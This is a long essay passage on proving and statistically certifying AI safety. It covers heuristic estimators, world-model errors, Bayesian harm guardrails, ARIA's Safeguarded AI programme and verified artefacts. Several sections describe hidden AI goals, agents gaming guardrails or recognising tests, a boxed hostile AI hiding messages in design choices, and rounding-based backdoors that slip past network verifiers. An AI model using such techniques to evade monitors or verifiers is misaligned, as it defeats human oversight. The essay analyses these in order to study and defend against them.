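Understanding how a network works can also shorten a proof about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) studied small one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. Running such a network on every possible list establishes its exact accuracy, but even for lists of four numbers below 64, there are 16.8 million to check. A shorter proof starts from an explanation of the network, for example that it attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. A program then uses the weights to compute a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy, assuming the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

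Gross and colleagues compared proofs that relied on different amounts of understanding of the network. More understanding allowed shorter proofs, but shortening a proof generally loosened the limit it established on accuracy. The limit stayed tighter when the explanation more closely matched how the network actually works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations. A wrong explanation can make the limit useless but can't make it false, so nobody has to trust the person who supplied the explanation.

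The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points, and 100 small unexplained effects each add or subtract 0.2. In the worst case they subtract 20, so the proof fails. If each sign were an independent coin flip, the effects would erase the lead only about once in 3.5 million cases. But if all 100 shared one sign, set by a single coin flip, the network would fail half the time. A heuristic estimator would presume independence and report 1 in 3.5 million, while a proof has to allow for every pattern that hasn't been ruled out.

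Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the worst-case requirement and accepting heuristic guarantees about typical cases. This would probably make the method work on larger networks, but the result would no longer be a proof. They tested only a toy task, and even there they could not significantly shorten the part of the proof that concerns copying.

### What such an estimate can support

A heuristic estimator's output carries no guarantee, however much computation it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues accept some estimates that are not bounds, provided the estimates converge with more computing time. ARC's methods do not yet meet that condition for a given network. Wu and colleagues' theorem limits the average error over random networks as their width grows. For a network of fixed width, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse, and nobody knows whether such a method can match sampling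 as the required accuracy increases.

A high estimated failure rate is a good reason to look for the failure, but a low one is a poor reason to approve a system, because one overlooked dependence can make the estimate wrong by a factor of a thousand or a billion. The safest use of these estimates is to decide where to sample. Even if the estimates direct sampling to the wrong region, a properly designed importance-sampling test still gives a valid bound, though a looser one.

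ARC ultimately wants to train networks to have low estimated failure rates. This could prevent failures that never occur in the training data, but training can also lower the estimate by replacing failures the estimator detects with ones it misses. Developers would therefore have to validate the estimator again on the trained network.

The obvious way to validate an estimator is to give it a small budget and compare its results with a much larger sample, as Wu and Hilton did. But for an event with probability 10^−9, their 4.3 billion samples contain only about four examples, and Parulekar and Liu put the resulting uncertainty at about 48%. The same precision at 10^−18 would take a billion times as many samples. Accuracy at 10^−9 is only weak evidence of accuracy at 10^−18, because errors can grow as events become rarer, as they do in the backlog example.

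Developers could also plant failures whose probabilities they know. They might train networks to misbehave when three conditions all hold, making the conditions independent in some networks and giving them a common cause in others. A second team would then estimate each network's failure rate without being told which kind it was. This would test the estimator at a failure rate of 10^−18 without anyone needing to observe a failure, though failures that arise on their own may be harder to find than planted ones.

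Another check doesn't require known probabilities. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* explores the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if the estimate rises every time the method accounts for more dependences, the latest estimate is probably still too low. But an estimator can pass this check and still be wrong if it never accounts for an important dependence.

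For the rarest events, the most convincing evidence would be a proof of the few assumptions behind the estimated probability. In the cooling plant, if an engineer proves that the pumps share only the mains supply and that the three faults are independent, 10^−9 becomes the exact probability of overheating in the model rather than an estimate.

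## Errors in the world model and the specification

The cooling plant overheats with probability 10^−9 only if each of the three faults has a probability of 1 in 1,000, which an engineer must estimate from records of past faults. Andrew Dickson made the general point in the 2024 essay criticising guaranteed safe AI that proofs apply to simplified representations of the world, not to the world itself. One of Dickson's examples is the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the code would not make the onboard software fail, but a defective transistor could still have stopped the software, and they had no proof about the landing.

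### A proof with a measured number in it

The proof that the backlog reaches 20 with probability at most 2^−20 assumes a rise probability of 1/3. If the real value is 0.4, the algebra is still correct, but the bound doesn't hold for the real backlog. The chance of reaching 20 is then (0.4/0.6)^20, or about 3 × 10^−4, which is about 315 times the proved bound.

An engineer can learn the real value only by watching the backlog, so a world model fitted to data is itself a statistical claim. Suppose a third of 12,434 observed steps were rises. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits the chance that such a frequency is misleadingly low. For n independent steps, the frequency falls short of the true probability by t or more with probability at most

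e^(−2nt²).

With n = 12,434 and t = 0.35 − 1/3, this comes to 0.1%. The engineer can therefore be 99.9% confident that the rise probability is at most 0.35. If the probability is 0.35, the chance of reaching 20 is (0.35/0.65)^20, which is about 4.2 × 10^−6, or 1 in 238,000.

This claim combines a statistical estimate with a proof. If the steps are independent and all have the same rise probability, the sampling procedure has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting its limit too low. If the limit is right, the chance that the backlog ever reaches 20 is provably at most 4.2 × 10^−6. Quoting only the second bound omits the first, which is more than 200 times as large.

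Even so, combining the proof with testing is efficient. Testing alone would need about 1.65 million complete runs without a failure to support the same figure at the same confidence. With the proof, 12,434 single steps are enough to support a claim about unlimited time.

It can do that only because the engineer assumed independence. Suppose instead that rises come in streaks, so that the probability of a rise is 2/3 after another rise but only 1/6 after a fall. In the long run a third of the steps are still rises, so their frequency doesn't reveal the streaks. But the probability that the backlog reaches 20 is now about 0.9%, roughly 2,000 times the repaired bound. The engineer could find the streaks by counting pairs of steps in the same data, but only if they thought to look. No check of the data would reveal a busy season that fell outside the recorded period.

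### Models that cover a range of possibilities

Ammann accepts that no model matches the world exactly, but argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a safety proof only needs an accurate model. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 can be true even if nobody knows what the temperature will be. Dickson also objects that engineers cannot measure a system's starting conditions in enough detail, and Ammann similarly answers that a limit often holds for a whole range of starting conditions.

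In the backlog example, suppose the rise probability never exceeds 0.35 but can change in any way from step to step. The function V(x) = (13/7)^(x−20) is still a supermartingale, because its expected next value equals V(x) at a rise probability of 0.35 and is lower for smaller ones. The bound of 4.2 × 10^−6 therefore holds for every such backlog, and the engineer doesn't have to decide how likely each rise probability is.

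The function 1.5^(x−20), whose failure bound of 1 in 3,325 looked loose earlier, has the same protection, because slack in a certificate can absorb errors in the model. It remains valid for every rise probability up to 0.4, where 1 in 3,325 is the exact failure probability.

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which nobody can assign probabilities. To account for it, the world models of Dalrymple and colleagues can leave people's behaviour open, and the verifier then checks the specification against every behaviour the model allows.

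A wider model, however, requires evidence beyond the observed frequency, which bounds the average rise probability but not the highest one. So 12,434 steps cannot show that the rise probability stays below 0.35 at every step. The engineer needs some other reason to believe that, such as a physical limit on how fast jobs can arrive. If the range has to include 1/2, the only valid upper bound on the probability of ever reaching 20 is 100%.

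### Certificates that leave the unknown numbers in

In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) prove results that hold for a whole region of unknown values. They treat each unknown number as an extra part of the state that never changes, which they call parameter flattening. A certificate is then a function V(x, u) of the state x and the unknown number u that must meet the supermartingale conditions for every u in the region.

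For the backlog, V(x, u) = (u/(1−u))^(20−x) works for every rise probability u below 1/2. Setting x to 0 gives the failure probability as a function of u, which is 2^−20 at u = 1/3, 4.2 × 10^−6 at 0.35 and 3 × 10^−4 at 0.4. When new data change the estimate of u, the engineer can calculate the new bound without a new proof. But u has to stay fixed during the run. If it varies, the engineer still needs a function that does not depend on u, like (13/7)^(x−20).

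Every unknown number also adds a dimension to the check. Mallik and Žikelić wrote a program that searches for polynomial certificates, so it would not find the formula above. They tested it on a continuous random walk with at most two unknowns. On two versions of the problem, the program settled 87.5% of the range of unknown values in under three minutes, but on the third it timed out after 15 minutes.

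One of the certificates in the paper fails when checked by hand. It is meant to limit the chance that the walker's position exceeds 90, whatever actions the controller takes. But if the controller always takes the largest action, 0.6, and the unknown drift is −0.125, which is inside the certified region, the position rises by an average of 0.225 per step after random noise. The expected value of V also rises, which breaks the rule. The error does not affect the paper's theorems, but it shows why people should run a separate checker on every certificate, including published ones.

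### Checking the model while the system runs

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for how much a proof is worth when the model may be wrong. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that a policy meets the specification for n steps. The policy should then meet it in the real world with probability at least (1−ε)^n. A grid controller that acts once a second, with ε at one in a million, gives these figures:

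| Period | Steps | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 3,600 | 99.6% |
| Day | 86,400 | 91.7% |
| Week | 604,800 | 54.6% |
| Year | 31.5 million | 2 × 10^−14 |

The rule is pessimistic because it counts every model error as a failure, but it shows how hard ε is to establish. A target of 1 in 10,000 per year requires an ε of about 3 × 10^−12. To show that with 95% confidence by watching for errors alone, the operators would need 30,000 years of error-free records, as long as they would need to test the controller directly.

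Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a short period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The benefit is that, between periods, operators can compare the model with the latest data and withdraw the proof if they no longer believe the model it rests on. Without such checks, splitting a year into 8,760 separate hours does not reduce the year's risk.

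A runtime monitor makes this comparison continuously. Ammann mentions Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned entirely in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. The springs have no certified error bound, but a monitor could detect when real play departs from the simulation and switch to a backup controller.

Detecting such errors takes time. For the backlog, a monitor can keep a score that starts at 1, multiply it by 1.2 after each rise and by 0.9 after each fall, and raise an alarm if it reaches 1,000. These factors compare a rise probability of 0.4 with one of 1/3. If 1/3 is right, the expected score stays at 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1%. If 0.4 is right, the score takes about 700 steps on average to trigger the alarm. But in runs that fail, the backlog reaches 20 after only 100 steps on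 average, usually before the alarm.

Watching for danger is often better than watching for errors in the model. Ammann describes an arrangement called the black-box simplex architecture, in which a simple backup controller stands by while an advanced one operates. The verifier only has to confirm, a step or two ahead, that the backup could still recover. Suppose an AI system drives a car towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and the backup, braking at 5 metres per second squared, needs 40 metres to stop. The car covers 2 metres in each step of a tenth of a second. At 45 metres from the wall the AI may continue, because 43 metres will still be enough. At 41 metres the backup has to brake at once, because one more step would leave only 39.

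This requires no proof about the AI's long-term behaviour, but it does depend on the model of the brakes. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop and hits the wall.

### A Bayesian bound on harm

So far the engineer has fixed the form of the model and left one or two numbers unspecified. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider many complete models, which they call theories. Each theory starts with a prior probability. As observations arrive, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted them well and lowers the probability of the rest, giving the posterior.

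One proposed guardrail is meant to reject dangerous actions even though nobody knows which theory is true. Its designers compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging everyone's predictions can hide a danger if that member is in the minority. Using the most alarming prediction is safe, but it lets the least credible member veto everything. Their bound uses the most alarming prediction among the theories that remain plausible.

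The method ranks theories from most to least probable and counts a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The theorem assumes a countable set of theories that includes the true one, and an α smaller than δ times the true theory's prior. Then, with probability at least 1−δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory, for every action at every moment. The observations need not be independent.

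The proof uses the gambling argument again. If the data come from the true theory, 1 divided by that theory's posterior is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. The true theory's posterior therefore stays above α with probability at least 1−δ, so the true theory remains among the plausible ones. A simpler result holds for independent observations. Once there are enough data, the single theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability gives a valid bound, but the theorem does not specify how many observations are enough.

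Suppose an engineer considers two theories of the backlog equally likely, one with a rise probability of 1/3 and the other 0.4, and sets δ to 1%, so α has to be just below 0.5%. At first both theories are plausible, and the failure bound is 1 in 3,325. After about 560 steps, if a third of them are rises, the 0.4 theory is no longer plausible and the bound falls to 1 in 1,048,576.

The bound falls this quickly because the engineer ruled out every other value in advance. If the real rise probability is 0.35, neither theory is true and the theorem does not apply. The posterior will settle on 1/3, the closer of the two, and the reported bound will be less than a quarter of the true risk. Adding more theories makes it more likely that one of them is true, but lowers the prior of each. If the true theory has a prior of 2^−100, an engineer who wants δ = 1% must set α below 10^−32, and almost any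 theory that the data have not flatly contradicted can then block an action.

An experiment in the paper shows the same trade-off. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten arms with unknown payoffs, and dies in an explosion if a payoff exceeds a threshold. There are 1,024 equally likely theories about the payoffs, so the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below 1/1,024. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 turns, a guardrail with α close to 0 led to few deaths but rejected almost every action, while one with α close to 1 rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged over the theories. The limit on risk per action also has to be set carefully, because accepting a 10% risk on each of 25 turns leads to a 93% chance of death.

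Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for realistic theories. Bengio and colleagues propose approximating it with neural networks. They list preventing an agent from finding loopholes in this estimate as an open problem.

### A predictor without goals

LawZero, a non-profit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, has since studied a different danger, which is that the system estimating the risks might itself develop hidden goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes a system that learns to estimate the posterior probability of statements about the world and is never rewarded in training for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the system estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm too much.

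Their theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway. They group all possible predictors by score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is a limit on how many times training can multiply that share. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

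Nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training favours such errors. Experiments could refute the claim that R is small, but could not establish it by themselves. If training strongly favoured dangerous predictors, the theorem would still be true, but C would be so large that the bound exceeded 100%.

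The theorem measures danger by the posterior's own predictions, so if the data leave out a hazard, a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly counts as safe. The guardrail also averages predictions across theories. If a theory with a posterior probability of 1% predicts certain disaster and all the others predict none, the average is 1%, whereas the 2024 bound could be 100%. The new theorem is about hidden goals and does not replace the earlier protection against a wrong model. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the argument rests on assumptions and does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or larger systems built on the predictor.

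### When the specification misses the point

If a specification requires a controller to keep the grid's frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz, the controller could meet it on a freezing night by switching off everybody's heat pumps. A proof that it met the specification would be valid, because the specification does not cover indoor temperature. An engineer who notices this can add a minimum indoor temperature, but has no way to prove that the list of requirements is now complete.

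It is hard even to begin listing what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification at all, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks classify whether a state is, for instance, an injury. This lets engineers use concepts they cannot define, but the proof then establishes only that the network will never classify the outcome as an injury.

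When a system optimises a measure, the gap between the measure and what it stands for grows, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a planner compares 10,000 plans, 100 of which are harmful, and a learned detector misses each harmful plan with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. A plan picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful and undetected. Now suppose that the harmful plans are the most profitable because they skip expensive precautions, and that the planner takes the most profitable plan that passes the detector. The chance of a harmful choice rises to 63%, because the planner will choose a harmful plan if the detector misses any of the 100. Proving that the chosen plan passes the detector does not reduce that chance.

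Dalrymple and colleagues sensibly want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. But this does not help in this example, where the pressure comes from the profits.

More data may not correct these errors either. A driver who stops at every red light may care about pedestrians or about fines, and no amount of footage from junctions with enforcement cameras will show which. Bengio and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in records of harm, comparing a theory that predicts harm with one that predicts what the records will show. The two fit the data equally well until the recording fails, and from then on the data favour the second theory, which is wrong. With a small enough α, both theories are likely to remain plausible up to that point, so a guardrail that counts tampering with the records as harm can try to block the first attempt.

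Engineers can also make the specification easier to write. Nobody has a formal definition of recognising a pedestrian correctly, but an engineer can express "the car never touches a pedestrian" in terms of positions. Another option is to forbid more than necessary. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that if an AI system may run arbitrary programs, and danger depends on what a program computes, no algorithm can block all the dangerous programs without also blocking some harmless ones. A finite blacklist cannot even block all the dangerous ones. A developer can still accept only programs in a restricted form that a checker can analyse, and reject the rest, including harmless ones.

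### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that using a world model, specification and verifier does not solve the safety problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Developers still have to convince people that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent their time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not matter. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several but objects to exaggerated claims for it.

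Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a good reason to prefer a written model to an unwritten one, but it does not show that the written assumptions are true or that all methods assume equally much. Someone who tests a car on real roads assumes that future traffic will resemble past traffic, but does not need equations for how other drivers behave.

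They also argue that an AI system can carry out a dangerous plan reliably only if it can predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible wherever the danger is real. But a safety proof needs limits that hold for every course of events the specification covers, while a plan needs accurate predictions along only one. The AI's own model may also be unreadable.

Moving the problem helps when the new problem is easier. For the backlog, estimating one probability from 12,434 steps is much easier than observing 1.65 million complete runs. Power engineers are similarly placed, because they already have equations for the grid and can measure most of the numbers in them. At the other extreme, Ammann grants that formally specifying safety for a chatbot seems intractable.

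DNA synthesis lies in between. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving synthesised DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann replies that nobody has to simulate a human body. One could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and confirming that no pair lets the virus in. That is a far smaller task, but it still requires reliable predictions for every pair, and it would rule out some useful gene therapies. It also covers only human infection, so a sequence for a virus that destroys wheat would pass.

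## Verifying what an AI produces instead of the AI itself

Nobody has a formula for the safe behaviour of a chatbot, but many things an AI system can make are much easier to specify. A program that unpacks compressed files, for example, must recover the original data and never crash. Developers can therefore leave the large model unverified and demand a proof only for the software, design or small neural network it produces. An artefact is called proof-carrying if it comes with a proof that a small program can check.

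The size of the model then doesn't affect the verification. Confirming the backlog certificate 2^(x−20) takes one line of algebra, whether a student or a trillion-parameter model proposed it. The AI system can also rewrite the artefact until a proof succeeds, whereas nobody can rewrite a frontier model this way.

The difficulty of verifying what an AI produces still depends on the size of the environment, so the curse of dimensionality can make even a small controller infeasible to check. Verification is therefore easiest for software, where symbolic arguments can often cover a huge number of cases at once.

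### From specification to deployment

*Formally verified 3D CSG*, a developer's project, provides a small example. The program combines solid shapes, for instance by subtracting a cylinder from a cube to make a hole. The workflow has four steps:

1. A person audits the specification, which is 93 lines long.
2. An AI system writes the program (about 1,000 lines) and a proof that it meets the specification (over 60,000 lines).
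3. A small trusted checker, here part of Lean, examines every step of the proof.
4. The developer deploys the program. The AI system that wrote it has no further part in running it.

A person has to read only about one line in 650. The checker rejects the proof if the AI system makes a mistake in it.

People still have to trust the specification, because no proof can show that it covers everything that matters. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and the assumptions around them as AI takes over the proofs. ARIA funds tools that show auditors edge cases and hidden assumptions.

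The proof must also be about the real program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to translate a software kit into Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus write that the bugs were real, but that finding them does not settle whether the code is correct. The proofs cover the Lean translation, which Claude also wrote.

Even a proof about the real program does not cover the software underneath it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and finding a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit. The overflow was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

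A proof about compiled machine code requires less trust than a proof about source code, because a faulty compiler cannot undermine it. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents such a proof for the whole execution of a Linux program on an x86 processor. Users still have to trust the mathematical model of the processor and operating system. They also need to know that the file they run is the one the checker examined, which they can confirm by comparing hashes.

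### How much software AI can verify

Before AI, such proofs took years of expert work. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers verified in 2009. It has 8,700 lines of C and about 200,000 lines of proofs and supporting material, according to Donaldson's *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years. Reverifying the kernel after the team added one feature took about one more person-year.

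Donaldson worked on formal methods for twelve years, then turned to fuzzing because the proofs did not scale. He now thinks the frontier models of late 2025 brought a step change in formal proof, and several projects support this view. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes AI models translating a textbook on verified programming from one proof language into another. People defined once what counts as a correct translation, and a program applied that definition to every statement. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes ten AI agents building a small programming language and proving that its optimisations were correct. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents writing security software, including encryption and the protocol that protects web connections.

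| Project | Size | Human effort |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 8,700 lines of code, 200,000 of proof | 20 person-years |
| Textbook translation (Theorem) | 1,276 statements | 2 person-days, against an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand |
| Programming language (de Moura) | 7,400 lines, including 52 theorems | One weekend, with no code written by people |
| Security software (Philipp) | 49,280 separate claims for the prover | 20–40 times less supervision than for comparable manual work |

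These projects prove different things, so their savings are not directly comparable. Philipp proved full correctness only for selected encryption routines, and for the rest proved only that no run-time errors occur. A program without such errors can still implement a standard incorrectly and fail to connect to anyone else's server. Philipp resolved some defects that the prover missed by comparing outputs with known answers, testing the software against other implementations, or having people review it.

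The largest result came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the property is a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every permitted input under 64 MB. An input of that size can take more than 2^500,000,000 values, so a fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of them.

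The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. These bugs are unusually direct evidence of what a proof adds to testing, because Anthropic and Theorem built the specifications from the existing fuzz tests.

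A library that returns a wrong answer without crashing still meets these specifications. For the Linux kernel's version of zlib, Claude also proved that the code follows the published standard for the file format. The 123 libraries were compiled for RISC-V processors. A copy compiled for the more common x86 processors has different instructions, so it needs its own proof.

### How ARIA's programme changed course

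ARIA has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Under Dalrymple, its original director, the programme set out in 2024 to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical domains rather than in ordinary software. Dalrymple hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. One strand would develop theory and tools, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results.

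In November 2025, shortly before the application deadline, ARIA cancelled the next phase of the machine-learning strand. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and that he thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably not select any of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools. Within a year, Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries had largely confirmed his forecast about the models.

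In the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, gave another reason for the new direction. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to be reached in time, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

Its first focus is cybersecurity, because AI is making attacks easier and there is a precedent for verified defences. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained red-team attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA adds that feedback is much faster in information technology, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, whose control signals now often travel over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

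The wider field gives this work fairly high priority. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks the verification of security properties ninth in importance and suggests that AI coding agents may make it practical at scale.

ARIA also funds Donaldson's Keystone project, which aims to build verified software for running language models. A proof about this software could show that it delivers the model's output correctly, but not that the output is safe. ARIA still plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, and to support neural certificates for learned controllers. But the programme ends in late 2027, and its early results will mainly show whether AI can write verified software. That goal is more achievable than the original one, but success would be only indirect evidence that AI can safely control physical systems.

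### What Dalrymple kept and what he gave up

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple says the engineering plan is still viable. Developers would treat unsafe AI "kind of like uranium", which is useful inside a suitable containment vessel. The AI system would work in a sealed container, and only artefacts with checked proofs would leave it. These could include small neural networks that each do one job.

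For physical threats, he suggests verifying that a factory has very narrow capabilities. For example, to help protect people from an engineered virus, one could verify that a robotic factory makes only masks and cannot make drones, without having to prove that a genetic sequence is harmless.

Dalrymple no longer assumes that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would adopt this method or an equivalent one. He cites a Reuters report from late 2025 about a Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. He argues that, whether or not the project works, China's leaders have enough reason to expect success that a general slowdown no longer serves their interests. He still thinks the United States and China could agree to keep the most capable models from the general public.

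In 2022 he estimated that the method would take five to ten years to develop, but he now thinks it would already have to be ready to prevent the deployment of extremely dangerous systems.

He therefore expects some AI systems to go rogue, but many more to be aligned, meaning they have good aims. He wants to give the aligned systems tools for proving things to each other so that they can cooperate against the rogue ones. This plan depends on his confidence that most systems will be aligned, and he puts the chance of doom below 5%. His evidence comes largely from his own conversations with models, and he admits that he cannot transfer it to other people. The original plan was attractive because nobody had to trust the AI, whereas the new one assumes that most AI systems can be trusted, without a proof or a statistical certificate to support that assumption.

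### Designs with only one right answer

An artefact can meet its specification and still contain something unwanted. Suppose a mask design has 1,000 details, each with two acceptable forms. A hostile AI system could use those choices to hide a message of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters.

Dalrymple's solution is to rank around 50 tie-breaking criteria, such as the smoothest shape and the most uniform curvature, so that only one design is best. The AI system then has to prove that no other design is as good, which leaves it only the choice of whether to answer.

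Proving that a design is the best is much harder than proving that it is acceptable. To prove a design acceptable, the AI system needs to analyse only that design, but to prove it the best, the system has to rule out all the others. With 1,000 two-way choices there are 2^1000 possible designs, so the curse of dimensionality returns unless the problem has a structure that the proof can exploit.

Dalrymple guesses that tasks with such specifications generate 5–12% of GDP. Even if he is right, at least 88% of GDP comes from tasks the method doesn't cover.

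### Advice, persuasion and open-ended agents

Much of that remainder is work whose value depends on how people respond to it. Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI system whether to close a ward. A checker could confirm the arithmetic in the reply, but not that the advice is good or that the reply mentions everything the manager should know.

Persuasion is even harder, because a message can mislead even if each sentence in it is true. For the same reason, Dalrymple thinks nobody should talk to a boxed AI system that may be hostile. Its replies are artefacts too, but proving them safe would require a world model of the reader's mind.

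An AI agent that sends emails, buys goods and changes its plans as it goes produces a long series of actions rather than one finished object. A verified program can limit some of these actions, for example by capping the agent's spending at £500 or restricting it to one folder. These limits hold whatever the agent does, but they don't prevent it from sending a dishonest email. Testing can measure how often agents do this, though the results can be misleading if the agent faces adversaries or recognises that it is being tested.

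### Where verified artefacts still need statistics

Learned controllers in physical settings often need both proofs and samples. Ammann envisions a single certificate covering a controller, its monitor and its backup. For car chargers, a proof might show that the backup always takes over before the voltage leaves its limits. But if the backup takes over every evening, many cars will be uncharged in the morning. How often it takes over depends on the weather and on drivers, so the operator has to measure this on a representative sample of days.

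Some learned components do allow a proof. Dalrymple points out that if a small network approximates the solution of a physical equation, one can substitute its output into the equation and measure the error. A sound verifier can then prove an upper bound on that error over a whole region.

Suppose a proof that a car will stop before a wall assumes that a neural network estimates the distance to within 2 metres. Nobody has a formula that picks out every image of a wall 40 metres away, so an engineer has to test the network on sampled scenes. Even with a statistical certificate that the error exceeds 2 metres in at most 1 in 10,000 images, a network processing ten images a second could still make one such error every 17 minutes of driving, on average.

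## Weighing proofs and statistics in one safety argument

The safety argument for that car rests partly on a proof about braking and partly on a statistical claim about distance estimates, and an assessor has to decide how far to trust each. A statistical certificate comes with explicit margins of doubt, ε and β. Published proofs and verification tools have been wrong often enough that an assessor can't treat a proof's chance of being wrong as zero, even though no such figure is attached to it.

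### Verified networks that fail

Computers round the result of almost every calculation, but many verifiers treat a network as if it computed with exact numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to attack image classifiers. They darkened an image as far as they could while the verifier still certified that no slight change to the pixels would alter its label. Then they took the permitted change that came closest to altering the label and added random noise of about one part in five million. Rounding errors then sometimes changed the label despite the certificate.

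Researchers tested 64 images on five standard ways of computing the same network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the network mislabelled even though the verifier had ruled this out. One method that gives up some accuracy for speed accounted for 32 of the 82. The test images came from the very edge of what the verifier would accept, so ordinary certified images would fail much less often, but an attacker would also look for images at that edge.

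The order of operations also matters. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, because the computer rounds 2^53 + 1 back to 2^53, whereas 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used sums like these as hidden switches in a network that reads handwritten digits. One version labelled 98.11% of digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another labelled 0.11% correctly when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at a time on the same graphics processor. None of the eight verifiers they tested reliably detected the switch that responds to precision.

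A rounding switch can get past a sound verifier, unlike the signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. The verifier can correctly prove that the exact network is safe even though the deployed copy fails.

Szász and colleagues think a practical verifier will need strong assumptions about the deployed system, such as a fixed precision and a fixed order of operations. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to widely spaced values, so that rounding can remove the errors. Giacobbe and colleagues avoided the problem similarly by rounding their certificates to integers. Certifying a slightly wider range of inputs than necessary guarantees nothing unless someone has bounded the rounding error.

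### Hidden counterexamples

Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. If one tool reports a proof and all the others reach no result, it is hard to tell whether the proof is valid. In the 2023 verification competition, a faulty interaction with an external solver caused a tool called Marabou to report proofs for every vision transformer problem in one set. This is a reason for caution about the 200 transformer proofs that ACT reported in 2026.

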